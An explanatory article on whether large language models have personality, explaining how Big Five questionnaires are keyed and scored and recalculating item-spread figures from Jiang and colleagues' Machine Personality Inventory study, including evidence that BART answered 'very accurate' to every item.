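# Whether large language models have personality: judging by the consistency of their answers, not their average trait scores

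## What a personality questionnaire measures and how it is scored

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving the models personality questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. They scored the answers by the psychologists' rules and often reported the averages as a personality, describing one model as fairly extraverted and another as very agreeable.

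Researchers disagree about whether the word "personality" fits language models. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested six models and concluded that the ones trained to follow instructions exhibit personalities. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, checked a larger body of findings against six features that psychologists expect of a personality trait, and concluded that language models do not fully meet any of them. Jiang and colleagues considered average scores, but they also held that the answers behind an average should agree with one another. Judging either the average or the level of agreement requires knowing how it is calculated.

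In this field, "personality" can also mean the manner that developers design for a model and describe in writing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic trains Claude with that document. Anyone can read such a description without testing the model, but a trait inferred from test answers is a claim about how the model actually responds. That claim may be false however carefully the developer wrote the description. The dispute over whether models have personality in the psychologist's sense is about the inferred trait.

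### Traits and the Big Five

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way. The review article *Personality Psychology* (2022) defines its field as the study of individual differences in thoughts, feelings and behaviours that persist over time and place. A person who talks all evening at one party may not be extraverted, but may simply have had good news that day. The textbook chapter *Personality Traits* describes a high scorer on extraversion as someone we expect to be sociable in different situations and over time.

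Zierahn and colleagues give a fuller list of features. They describe a trait as something internal to the person, fairly stable over time and consistent across situations, that distinguishes one individual from another, influences what they do, and summarizes it fairly. A questionnaire taken once addresses only some of these features, since it yields self-descriptions from a single occasion. A psychologist who infers a trait from those answers relies on a long record of research showing that people's self-descriptions correlate with other measures, such as ratings by acquaintances, and nobody can assume that the same correlations hold for a language model.

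Most of the work on models uses the Big Five, a scheme that sums up human personality in five broad traits:

- Openness to experience: curiosity, imagination, an interest in art and ideas.
- Conscientiousness: being organised, hard-working and reliable.
- Extraversion: being sociable, assertive and energetic.
- Agreeableness: compassion, respect for others and a readiness to trust them.
- Neuroticism: a proneness to anxiety, low spirits and irritation.

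The initials spell OCEAN, so some papers report "OCEAN scores". The names vary slightly. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John call neuroticism "negative emotionality" because "neurotic" still sounds like a diagnosis. They call openness "open-mindedness" because people outside psychology tend to think "openness" means being open with other people, which is closer to extraversion.

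Each of the five traits is broad, and psychologists divide them into narrower traits called facets. Soto and John give extraversion three (sociability, assertiveness and energy level), while other schemes have six or more. A person can be high on one facet and middling on another. Someone who takes charge of every meeting and then goes home to read alone isn't contradicting themselves, but their answers to extraversion questions will be less uniform than those of someone who is both assertive and sociable.

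### The two families of inventory

A self-report inventory is a list of short statements, called items, and the respondent rates how well each one describes them. The procedure does not check the answers against the facts. Research on language models often uses two families of inventory.

One questionnaire comes from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of more than 3,000 items that anyone may copy, edit or translate without permission or fee. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg used it to build a 300-item inventory, known as the IPIP-NEO because it imitates a commercial questionnaire called the NEO. *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) shortens this to 120 items. Each of the Big Five traits has six facets with four items each, or 24 items per trait. Johnson analysed the answers of 619,150 people who had taken the short version online,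 and Jiang and colleagues used those answers as their human benchmark.

The other family is the Big Five Inventory, or BFI. The original, from 1991, has 44 items. Soto and John revised it as the BFI-2, which has 60 items, 12 for each trait. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* page also offers forms of 30 and 15 items, but recommends the full one for most studies because it is more reliable and valid. The 15-item form is also less useful for studying how consistent a respondent's answers are, because it leaves only three answers per trait to compare.

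Both families use five response options, scored from 1 to 5. The options run from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate" on IPIP items and from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly" on the BFI. IPIP items are short phrases such as "Make friends easily", while BFI items tend to pair an adjective with a synonym or brief explanation, as in "Is outgoing, sociable".

### Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items

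Agreeing with "Make friends easily" suggests more extraversion, so psychologists call it a forward-keyed item, while "Keep others at a distance" is reverse-keyed because agreeing with it suggests less. Before combining the answers, they flip the reverse-keyed ones. The scoring rule published by IPIP gives "very accurate" 5 points on a forward-keyed item and 1 point on a reverse-keyed item, and scores the other options in order. Flipping an answer means subtracting it from 6, so a 5 becomes a 1, a 4 becomes a 2, and a 3 stays the same.

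Whether an item is forward-keyed or reverse-keyed depends on the trait it is used to measure. "Get stressed out easily" is forward-keyed in Johnson's inventory, which measures neuroticism. The same item is reverse-keyed in the 50-item sample questionnaire from IPIP, because that questionnaire measures the opposite pole, emotional stability. Comparing two published profiles therefore requires knowing which pole each was scored on.

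Questionnaires use both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items to keep respondents attentive and to offset a habit of agreeing. According to IPIP, if all the extraversion items are grouped together and keyed in the same direction, respondents may work out what is being measured and give every item the same answer. Mixing the traits and alternating the keys makes people read the items. Soto and John add that some people tend to agree with statements whatever their content, and that equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items make this tendency cancel out of the average.

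The BFI-2 is balanced in this way, with six forward-keyed and six reverse-keyed items for every trait. Johnson's 120 items are not balanced overall. Of the 24 items for each trait, 18 are forward-keyed for extraversion, 17 for neuroticism, 12 for openness, 11 for conscientiousness and 7 for agreeableness. Johnson deliberately gave balance less priority than choosing items whose answers vary together across many respondents, and had seen little convincing evidence that habits of agreeing or disagreeing matter much in personality measurement. Assuming that they don't may be reasonable for human volunteers, particularly after screening out the inattentive ones, as Johnson did. It is a much larger assumption to make about a language model, and the test that Jiang and colleagues built for models draws its items from the same source.

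### Scoring a pair by hand

Jiang and colleagues' example items include two for extraversion. "Feel comfortable around people" is forward-keyed, and "Let things proceed at their own pace" is reverse-keyed, presumably because extraverts tend to be assertive and energetic and like to push things along. Only the first is among Johnson's 120 items. Suppose two people rate both statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

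| | Comfortable around people (forward-keyed) | Own pace (reverse-keyed) | Scored answers | Trait score | Item spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 3 | 4 and 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 5 and 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Anna's 4 stands, and her 3 becomes 6 − 3 = 3. Ben's 5 stands, and his 4 becomes 6 − 4 = 2. The trait score is the average of the scored answers, and it is 3.5 for both. (IPIP's own rule adds the answers up instead of averaging them. The information is the same: a total of 84 over 24 items is an average of 3.5.)

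The item spread, written σ, is the standard deviation of one respondent's scored answers across the items of one trait. To get it, take each scored answer's distance from the trait score, square the distances, average the squares and take the square root:

σ = √[ ((s₁ − m)² + (s₂ − m)² + … + (s_N − m)²) / N ]

Here s₁ to s_N are the scored answers, m is the trait score and N is the number of items. Both of Anna's answers lie 0.5 from her average, so her spread is 0.5. Ben's lie 1.5 from his, so his spread is 1.5. On a scale from 1 to 5, the spread can range from 0, when every scored answer is the same, to 2, when half are 1 and half are 5.

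Two items are far too few to draw conclusions about Anna or Ben, and Ben may be candid, since many people enjoy company and are in no hurry. But the example shows that a trait score leaves out how a person answered each item. A published extraversion score of 3.5 could come from either pattern of answers, or from many others.

Scorers have to flip the answers to reverse-keyed items before calculating the standard deviation as well as the average. Johnson's friendliness facet, for example, has two forward-keyed items ("Make friends easily" and "Feel comfortable around people") and two reverse-keyed items ("Avoid contacts with others" and "Keep others at a distance"). A friendly person might answer 4, 5, 2 and 1. Those raw answers average 3, the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.58, which would suggest a respondent with no leaning and little consistency. Flipping the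 last two answers gives 4, 5, 4 and 5, for a trait score of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

A trait score also has to be compared with other people's scores, because the average person doesn't necessarily score 3, the middle of the scale. In the human sample that Jiang and colleagues scored, the mean was 3.41 for extraversion, 3.66 for agreeableness and 2.80 for neuroticism. Anna and Ben, at 3.5, are about as extraverted as the average person in that sample.

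### Giving the test to a model

Researchers usually turn each item into a multiple-choice question. In the version by Jiang and colleagues, the prompt (the text the model receives) states the item in the second person, for instance "You feel comfortable around people", and tells the model to choose how accurately the statement describes it. The five options run from A for "very accurate" to E for "very inaccurate". The researchers then use the key to convert the letter into a number, so an A scores 5 on a forward-keyed item and 1 on a reverse-keyed item. They give the model one item at a time, with no sample answers.

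They also set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. The item spread therefore reflects differences between the model's answers to different statements rather than chance.

Respondents must choose from a list that has no option for "this does not apply to me". People seldom need that option, but its absence is a bigger problem for models. Zierahn and colleagues single out "I leave my belongings around" as an item that cannot apply to a model, which has no belongings. They add that, in several studies, models often refused to answer such items. When a model does pick a letter, the scoring rule turns it into a number, as it would a letter picked at random, so having an extraversion score is no evidence that a model has any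 extraversion.

The basic test gives the model no persona, meaning no instruction to play a particular character. Adding one can change the scores a lot. When Jiang and colleagues put a generated description of an agreeable person before the questions, the agreeableness score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 3.58 to 5.00, and its item spread fell from 1.22 to 0 because every scored answer was a 5. This shows that the model can keep up a part through 24 questions, which is useful to know for building a chatbot with a certain manner, but it tells us little about how the model answers without a persona.

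In other respects, a model's situation differs from that of a person filling in a questionnaire. Under the IPIP instructions, people describe themselves in comparison with others they know of the same sex and roughly the same age, and a model has no such acquaintances. A person can also look back at earlier answers to stay consistent, but a model that receives each item in a fresh conversation can't, so any agreement among its answers must have another source. IPIP sets no standard procedure for administering its items, on the grounds that their order and the number of response options generally make little difference to the results. This advice is about human respondents, so researchers who test models have to establish for themselves whether it also applies to models.

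## The argument that consistency, not the average score, shows a trait

In *MPI*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that a model's average score cannot show that it has a personality, but that agreement among its answers can. *MPI*, posted in May 2022, is the first version of *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, the paper introduced above. Jiang and colleagues presented a heavily revised version in 2023 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Both versions make the same argument but base it on different models.

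### The steps of the argument

1. Any set of answers has an average. A model that picks options at random still gets an extraversion score, so the score alone is no sign of extraversion.
2. Personality is a set of consistent behaviours.
3. A model with a stable trait should therefore respond similarly to every item that measures the trait, and its item spread (σ) should be small.
4. Constant answering does not produce a small spread, because a model that always picks "very accurate" scores 5 on forward-keyed items and 1 on reverse-keyed ones.
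5. Individual people have stable personalities, so the average person's item spread shows how much consistency to expect. A model with a personality should match it.
6. Some models do match it, so those models exhibit personalities.

Jiang and colleagues use "personality" to mean only behaviour, because a machine's thoughts and feelings are hard to examine. They add that their result does not imply that a model is human or conscious.

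A model that answers 3 to everything would still pass as consistent, because flipping a 3 leaves it at 3 and the spread is 0. Jiang and colleagues write in a footnote that an average of 3 indicates no clear tendency, and that a model shows an evident personality "if and only if" its score is consistently high or consistently low. The average therefore matters too, as a second condition alongside the spread. They don't say how far from 3 the average has to be. The human average for neuroticism is 2.80, so on a strict reading the typical person might not have an evident level of neuroticism either.

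Dropping the footnote changes which models look stable. In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) calculated the same spread for nine later models on the 44-item BFI and credited two of them, Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b, with human-level stability. Both models scored 3.00 on extraversion and neuroticism with a spread of 0.00, so they answered 3 to every item for those traits. Both scored 3.10 on openness with a spread of 0.30. By the footnote's rule, these answers are evidence of no tendency.

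Expecting similar answers also assumes that the items measure the same trait in a model as in a person. For this, Jiang and colleagues rely on psychological studies that validated the items on people. One of their sample items is "Know the answers to many questions", which is reverse-keyed for agreeableness, perhaps because people who say this about themselves tend to act a little superior. A language model that rates the statement "very accurate" may be right, but the answer scores 1 out of 5 for agreeableness and increases the spread of the model's scores, although the model has not contradicted itself. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding by Zierahn and colleagues that Johnson's 120 items have insufficient content validity for language models, meaning that they do not adequately cover the traits when the respondent is a model. Inventories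 rewritten for models had better content validity, but the answers still did not group into the Big Five. A large spread may therefore mean that the model lacks the trait, or that the items don't measure a single trait in a model.

### The inventory, the models and the human baseline

Jiang and colleagues published their test, the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), in a 120-item form, with 24 items for each of the Big Five traits, and a 1,000-item form. The file for each form lists every statement with its trait and key, so anyone can repeat the scoring.

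The 2023 version covers six models. BART, GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX, which the researchers call vanilla models, had learned from large collections of text but had no general training in following instructions. T0++, Alpaca and GPT-3.5, which they call aligned, had that training. The models differ greatly in size. GPT-Neo, for example, has 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while GPT-3.5 has 175 billion. All six are now several generations old.

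The researchers set the temperature to 0, which removed randomness from the answers, but they wrote separate prompts for different models, choosing wording that got usable answers. GPT-3.5 chose from lettered options that began with "very accurate", while T0++ chose from numbered options that began with "very inaccurate". The prompts may explain some of the differences between the models' spreads.

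For the human baseline, Jiang and colleagues calculated a trait score and the spread of item answers for each of Johnson's 619,150 respondents, then averaged each measure across respondents. This is the right comparison for the argument because it measures how much one person's answers vary, not how much people differ from one another. It rests on their stated assumption that an individual's personality is valid and stable.

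### Checking the conclusion against the figures

These are the item spreads on the 120-item test for the three aligned models and for people:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.69 |
| Alpaca | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| T0++ | 0.95 | 0.47 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Humans | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

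Jiang and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 and Alpaca reach human-level internal consistency, their term for a small item spread, on all five traits. The figures support this for Alpaca, but GPT-3.5's spread is larger than the human one on every trait, by 20% for agreeableness and 66% for openness.

GPT-3.5's openness answers had a spread of 1.76, close to the maximum of 1.94 for 24 answers averaging 3.50. Given that average and spread, at least 19 of the 24 scored answers must have been a 1 or a 5, with twelve or thirteen 5s and six or seven 1s. A respondent who answers like this is describing someone very open on some items and very closed on others.

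GPT-3.5 is also less consistent than models that the researchers regard as having no stable personality. GPT-Neo, a far smaller model without instruction training, has a smaller spread than GPT-3.5 on every trait except agreeableness. On the 1,000-item test in Jiang and colleagues' appendix, GPT-3.5's spreads run from 1.40 to 1.73 and GPT-NeoX's are smaller on all five traits, so the result is not an accident of the shorter test. This also counts against the researchers' observation that consistency correlates with general capability, because GPT-3.5 was by far the largest of the six models and among the least consistent.

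The NeurIPS version contains both the sentence and the figures, so the group did not correct the mismatch before publication. It may come from the 2022 version, which tested the older GPT-3 instead of GPT-3.5 and did not include Alpaca. In that version, Jiang and colleagues said that GPT-3 and T0++ had human-level consistency. Its σ column contains variances, the squares of the standard deviations. One entry is 4.00, although a standard deviation on this scale cannot exceed 2, and the entries for models that appear in both versions are the squares of the later ones. Taking square roots gives GPT-3 standard deviations of 1.04, 0.57, 1.11, 1.14 and 0.88, in the order of the table above. These are close to the human figures except on conscientiousness, where GPT-3 was more consistent. The statement was fair for GPT-3, and the group may have carried it over to GPT-3.5 when they changed models.

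GPT-3.5's entries in the 2023 version cannot also be variances, which would make the true spreads smaller. The squares of 24 answers that average 3.50 add up to 24 × (3.50² + variance). If the variance were 1.76, the total would be 336.24, or between 336.1 and 336.4 allowing for rounding. No whole number falls in that range, but the answers are whole numbers, so their squares must add up to one. If 1.76 is a standard deviation, the range includes 368, so that reading is possible.

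Jiang and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5's and Alpaca's average scores are close to the human averages on most traits. But their argument starts from the premise that average scores don't show personality, so this similarity is no evidence of it. Their remaining evidence is that Alpaca, and arguably T0++, answered about as consistently as people do.

### Low spread or human-like spread

T0++ is only "arguably" a success because Jiang and colleagues describe the standard in two ways. They write that a stable personality should result in lower variance, which makes a spread of 0 ideal. They also write that a model with a personality should match the human average, and by that standard a spread of 0 is about as far off as a spread of 2.

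T0++ has a smaller spread than people on four traits and almost the same spread on extraversion. If a smaller spread is better, T0++ has the strongest claim to a personality of the six models, and a stronger one than the average person. Alpaca ranks first if the criterion is closeness to people. Its spreads differ from the human ones by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.19 for T0++ and 0.52 for GPT-3.5, which ranks fifth, ahead of BART. The researchers listed T0++ among the human-level models in 2022 but not in 2023, although its results had not changed.

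They also don't say how close to the human average a model's spread must be to count as human-like. They report the average of people's spreads but not how much those spreads vary from person to person. GPT-3.5 would be an erratic respondent within the human range if many people have spreads around 1.5, but outside that range if hardly anyone does.

It is also unclear whether a small spread is meant to be only necessary for personality or also sufficient. Jiang and colleagues call consistency "essential", and say that a model's spread should match the human one if it has a personality. Both statements make consistency a necessary condition, so a model could be consistent and still lack a personality. Yet in their results section they treat the spread as indicating that personality exists, and the footnote's "if and only if" makes a small spread sufficient once the average is far enough from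 3. Even if a model with a personality would answer consistently, consistent answers show that a model has a personality only if nothing else produces them.

The weaker reading is easier to defend, and their appendix supports it. There they base their claim that machine personality exists on three kinds of evidence together: consistency, a check that the model understands the questions, and human judgements of essays.

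### The model's explanations and the judges' essays

To check whether GPT-3.5 understood the statements, Jiang and colleagues asked it to choose an option and explain why. They print one example for each trait. GPT-3.5 rated "You love large parties" as moderately accurate and explained that it enjoys attending large parties but doesn't necessarily love them. The explanation fits the answer, so the model had evidently processed the statement. But the explanation is untrue, since GPT-3.5 has never been to a party. And if a model picks its option first, it can write a plausible reason for any choice, so the choice could be arbitrary even when the explanation fits.

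GPT-3.5 also agreed with every statement in the five examples, including "You tend to be lazy" and "You dislike yourself". Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that models often agree with both an item and its reverse, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Doing this on a mixed-keyed inventory produces a large spread like GPT-3.5's, but five answers are too few to tell whether that was the cause.

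The essays come from what psychologists call a vignette test, in which the respondent reads about a situation and writes what they would feel and do. There was one situation for each trait. For extraversion, the writer is waiting at a party full of strangers for a friend who is late. For agreeableness, a housemate has used leftover paint on the writer's room without asking. GPT-3.5 wrote three essays on each situation, one prompted to be high on the trait, one prompted to be low on it, and a neutral one with neither prompt. The researchers recruited 100 people online and asked whether each high or low essay showed more or less of the trait than the neutral one. Fifty judged essays written with the researchers' own prompting method, and the other fifty judged essays from a rival method that searched for effective trait words.

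With the group's method, the judges recognised the intended direction between 68% and 92% of the time for nine of the ten essays, where guessing would give 50%. The exception was low conscientiousness, at 45%. In the situation used for that essay, the writer is working late and notices a strange smell and a haze in the corridor. The writer in the printed low-conscientiousness essay responds carefully, looking for the source, calling maintenance or the fire brigade, warning colleagues and evacuating.

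The other results are good evidence that a persona prompt changes what GPT-3.5 writes as well as which options it picks. But they cover only ten essays, however many people read them. They also only compare the model with a persona prompt to the same model without one, so they cannot show that GPT-3.5 has a personality when nobody assigns it one. Even for assigned personalities, essays may be an easy test. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) describes four experiments that put models with personality prompts into two classic psychological set-ups, the Milgram obedience experiment and the Ultimatum Game, a bargaining task. In two of the four, the models' behaviour changed in the opposite direction from that of people with the trait, and in a third it did not change significantly.

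### How persona prompts change the spread

Jiang and colleagues built their persona prompts in three stages. They began with a plain sentence such as "You are an extraversive person", replaced it with a list of words that psychologists associate with the trait, and had the model expand the list into a short portrait of such a person. They did this for GPT-3.5 and, in an appendix, for Alpaca. The item spreads for the trait that each portrait described were as follows:

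| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without a persona | 1.76 | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.69 |
| GPT-3.5 with the persona | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.42 |
| Alpaca without a persona | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Alpaca with the persona | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.85 |

GPT-3.5's trait scores rose and its spread fell on all five traits, though not by much on neuroticism. For conscientiousness, the plain sentence alone took the average to 4.96 and the spread to 0.20. More surprisingly, a portrait of an open, conscientious, extraverted or agreeable person also lowered GPT-3.5's spreads on all four other traits, to between 0.60 and 1.22. So GPT-3.5 came close to human consistency in these experiments only after the researchers told it what kind of person to be.

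Alpaca's scores rose on the targeted traits, but their spread increased on all five traits. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to Alpaca's size, suggesting that smaller models respond less to such prompts and cannot keep the traits apart. The two models they credit with human-level consistency show it under opposite conditions, Alpaca without a persona and GPT-3.5 with one.

The exact wording also matters. The group had GPT-4 rewrite each portrait five times and tested GPT-3.5 with the new versions. The original agreeable portrait produced an average of 5.00 and a spread of 0, while the rewritten ones produced averages from 4.58 to 4.75 and spreads from 0.66 to 0.81. The perfect result depended on the original wording, though the rewritten portraits still produced high scores and fairly consistent answers.

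### Whether consistency under a persona is only instruction-following

An obvious objection is that a model with a persona prompt is following the prompt. Its training text included many descriptions of agreeable people, so when the prompt describes another, the model gives the answers such a person would give. Jiang and colleagues instead interpret the results to mean that the training text contains many personalities, that the model shows an average of them by default, and that the prompt brings out one the model already had. Scores would rise and their spread would fall under either account, so the persona experiments cannot show which is right.

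A prompt can easily reverse the result, which supports the instruction-following account. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), the same model took the BFI-2 twice, and scored 5.00 on extraversion when prompted to be extraverted and 1.27 when prompted to be introverted. A score of 5.00 requires a 5 on every extraversion item after reverse-scoring. Since half of those items are reverse-keyed, the model could not have scored 5.00 by agreeing with everything. It responded to the content of the items, and did so consistently in both roles. If a small spread and an average far from 3 were enough for a model to have a trait, this model would be both extremely extraverted and extremely introverted, depending on the prompt.

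Li and colleagues report an even larger swing. The model Qwen-turbo scored 5.00 on all five traits with portraits made by Jiang and colleagues' method, and 1.00 on all five with the opposite portraits, with no spread either time. Their result is weaker evidence because they don't mention flipping reverse-keyed answers when they describe the scoring. Without flipping, scores of 5.00 would only mean that the model agreed with every statement.

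A defender of the argument could reply that a model's ability to adopt a persona doesn't prove that it has no tendencies of its own, just as an actor who plays a recluse convincingly may still be outgoing at home. That is fair, but evidence of those tendencies would have to come from the answers the model gives without a persona, and GPT-3.5's were scattered. The persona results are still useful as a limited check on the measure. When researchers give a capable model a clear description to follow, its item spread goes down, so the spread does respond to whether the answers follow a common theme, though it doesn't show whether the theme came from the prompt or from the model.

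One way to test a model's personality without a persona prompt is to train the personality into the model first. *More Than Just Style* (2026) compares this method with persona prompting, using a questionnaire that offers choices between "Feeling" and "Thinking", two opposed preferences from the Myers–Briggs type test. One model initially chose the Feeling option 63.0% of the time. After training towards Feeling, it did so 82.6% of the time without a persona prompt, while the untrained version reached 93.5% with a prompt alone. Prompting changed the answers more than training did in all three models that allow the comparison. But the trained models had no persona instruction to follow, so the objection doesn't apply to them in its simple form. The researchers' training had made the tendency part of the model.

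Training can also make answers steadier without producing the personality that the researchers wanted. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, trained five models on about 2,100 essays whose writers had been classed as high or low on each of the Big Five. The models' questionnaire answers became about 15% to 33% less variable. This measure pools answers across 32 personality profiles, so it is not the item spread of a single respondent. The researchers then tested how many of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits each model could reproduce. Chance would give 1. The best result was 3, from a model that had not yet been trained on the essays, and none of the trained models got more than 2 right.

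## Calculating what constant, random and midpoint answers would score

If a respondent ignores the statements, its results depend only on which options it picks and how many of the items are reverse-keyed, so we can calculate whether it could also get a small item spread.

### A formula for constant answering

Suppose a model gives the same option, c, to every item for a trait, and a share p of those items is forward-keyed. The scoring leaves c unchanged on the forward-keyed items and turns it into 6 − c on the others. The trait score is therefore

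trait score = pc + (1 − p)(6 − c)

The scored answers take only two values, which are |2c − 6| apart. The forward-keyed answers lie (1 − p) of that distance from the average, and the reverse-keyed answers lie p of it away. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the share of items gives a variance of (2c − 6)² × [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²]. The bracket simplifies to p(1 − p), so

σ = |2c − 6| × √(p(1 − p))

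The first factor depends on how far the chosen option is from the middle of the scale. It is 4 for an answer of 1 or 5, 2 for an answer of 2 or 4, and 0 for a 3. The second factor peaks at 0.5 when half the items are reverse-keyed and falls to 0 when all are keyed the same way.

Take ten extraversion items, five of each key:

| Respondent | Trait score | Item spread |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5, or always 1 | 3.0 | 2.00 |
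| Always 4, or always 2 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Always 3 | 3.0 | 0.00 |
| Any option at random, in the long run | 3.0 | 1.41 |
| Consistent extravert | 4.4 | 0.49 |

The extravert in the last row has scored answers of 5, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 5. If the items alternate between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed, starting with forward-keyed, the raw answers were 5, 2, 4, 1, 4, 2, 5, 2, 4 and 1. To give these answers, the respondent had to agree with some statements and disagree with others based on their content.

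On a balanced inventory, every constant answer gives an average score of exactly 3. Jiang and colleagues require a score away from 3 in a footnote, so on such an inventory they exclude all constant answering as well as respondents with no clear tendency. This includes constant 3s, which would count as perfectly consistent if judged by spread alone. Their own inventory is not balanced, so the requirement gives less protection against constant answering there.

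### Random answers

A respondent who picks each of the five options equally often has scored answers with a variance of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2, and a spread of √2, or about 1.41. Keying makes no difference, because a flipped random answer is still random. On ten items the typical spread is slightly lower, about 1.3, because so few answers vary a little less around their own average than around 3.

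Random answers can produce a trait score that looks like a real tendency. With 24 items per trait, random answering gives each score a standard error of 0.29. More than a third of random respondents would score at least half a point from the midpoint of 3 on one or more of the five traits, and someone reading only the averages could describe them as rather extraverted or disagreeable.

Psychologists use the spread to detect people who answer at random. Marjanovic, Holden and colleagues (2015), in *The inter-item standard deviation (ISD)*, gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to 134 students and generated 134 sets of random answers. The spread over the five traits averaged 0.92 for the students and 1.40 for the random answers. (The researchers divided by N − 1 instead of N, which raises the figures by about 4% on 12 items.) The spread for a single trait distinguished students from random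 answers with 80% to 89% accuracy, and the average over all five traits did so with about 96% accuracy. Marjanovic and Holden (2019), in *Differentiating Conscientious from Indiscriminate Responders in Existing NEO-Five Factor Inventory-3 Data*, compared the averaged spread with five other checks in three existing samples. The averaged spread was the most accurate, at 97% on average.

These results support part of Jiang and colleagues' argument, because people who read the questions have much smaller spreads than a random number generator. But in this research a small spread is a sign that someone paid attention, and the researchers already assumed that attentive people have traits.

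GPT-NeoX, one of the models in Jiang and colleagues' study, scored very much like the random number generator. On the 1,000-item test, its trait scores were between 2.98 and 3.05 and its spreads between 1.34 and 1.41. These summary figures do not distinguish its choices from random ones, although the choices were not literally random because the temperature was set to zero. In the shorter test, GPT-3.5's spread exceeded the random figure of 1.41 on four of the five traits. A spread above 1.41 means that a respondent uses the ends of the scale more than chance would, and that the scored answers fall at both ends.

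Random answers can also look more consistent than people's. A respondent who avoids the two extreme options and picks at random among 2, 3 and 4 has a spread of √(2/3), or about 0.82, which is below the human average of about 1.03. The trait scores would still be close to 3, so the average is again needed to detect the random answering.

### BART's personality profile

BART, the oldest kind of model in the study, had the largest spread on every trait. Jiang and colleagues used a version that other researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and had it classify each statement under one of the five options. The table compares BART's published results with those of two imaginary respondents who each give the same answer to every item. Each cell shows the trait score, with the item spread in brackets.

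| | Forward-keyed items out of 24 | BART | Always "very accurate" | Always "moderately accurate" | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 12 | 3.00 (2.00) | 3.00 (2.00) | 3.00 (1.00) | 3.44 (1.06) |
| Conscientiousness | 11 | 2.83 (1.99) | 2.83 (1.99) | 2.92 (1.00) | 3.60 (0.99) |
| Extraversion | 18 | 4.00 (1.73) | 4.00 (1.73) | 3.50 (0.87) | 3.41 (1.03) |
| Agreeableness | 7 | 2.17 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.82) | 2.58 (0.91) | 3.66 (1.02) |
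| Neuroticism | 17 | 3.83 (1.82) | 3.83 (1.82) | 3.42 (0.91) | 2.80 (1.03) |

The columns for BART and for humans come from Jiang and colleagues, and the counts of forward-keyed items come from Johnson's published key. The two "always" columns come from applying the formula above to those counts. On extraversion, for example, always answering 5 gives 18 items scored 5 and six scored 1, so the average is (90 + 6)/24 = 4.00 and the spread is 4 × √(0.75 × 0.25) = 1.73.

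All ten of BART's figures match constant answering to the second decimal place. Jiang and colleagues do not print BART's individual answers, so we have to infer them, but it almost certainly answered "very accurate" all 120 times. The spreads are so large that every scored answer must have been a 1 or a 5. If BART had picked one of the two end options at random for each item, the chance of getting the same number of 5s as constant answering on all five traits would have been about one in twelve million. We can't tell from the scores whether BART chose "very accurate" because it expresses agreement or because it came first in the list.

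Compared with people, BART scores as extraverted, disagreeable and highly neurotic, with agreeableness 1.49 points below the human average and neuroticism 1.03 points above it. This profile comes entirely from how the items are keyed. Saying yes to everything raises the extraversion and neuroticism scores, because most of those items are forward-keyed, while it lowers the agreeableness score, because most of those items are reverse-keyed. A model that always answered "very inaccurate" would get the opposite profile, scoring as introverted (2.00), agreeable (3.83) and calm (2.17).

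A respondent who always gives the same answer would get different trait scores on different questionnaires. Johnson also lists the shares of forward-keyed items in two longer inventories, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the commercial NEO PI-R. On a scale from 1 to 5, always choosing the strongest agreement would score 2.60 for agreeableness on the first and 3.16 on the second, which would make the respondent look disagreeable on one and slightly agreeable on the other. BART's scores also changed with the test. Its extraversion fell from 4.00 on the 120-item test to 3.28 on the 1,000-item test, and its agreeableness rose from 2.17 to 2.92. Its answers on the longer test were again spread as widely as those averages allow, so it was still choosing only the lowest and highest options.

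Jiang and colleagues anticipated this kind of constant answering. They do not connect it with BART, but their criterion still gives the right result. BART's spreads are nearly twice the human ones, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the untuned models lack stable personalities. Reading only the averages would have been a serious mistake, which is a good reason to report the spread.

### A constant answer with a human spread

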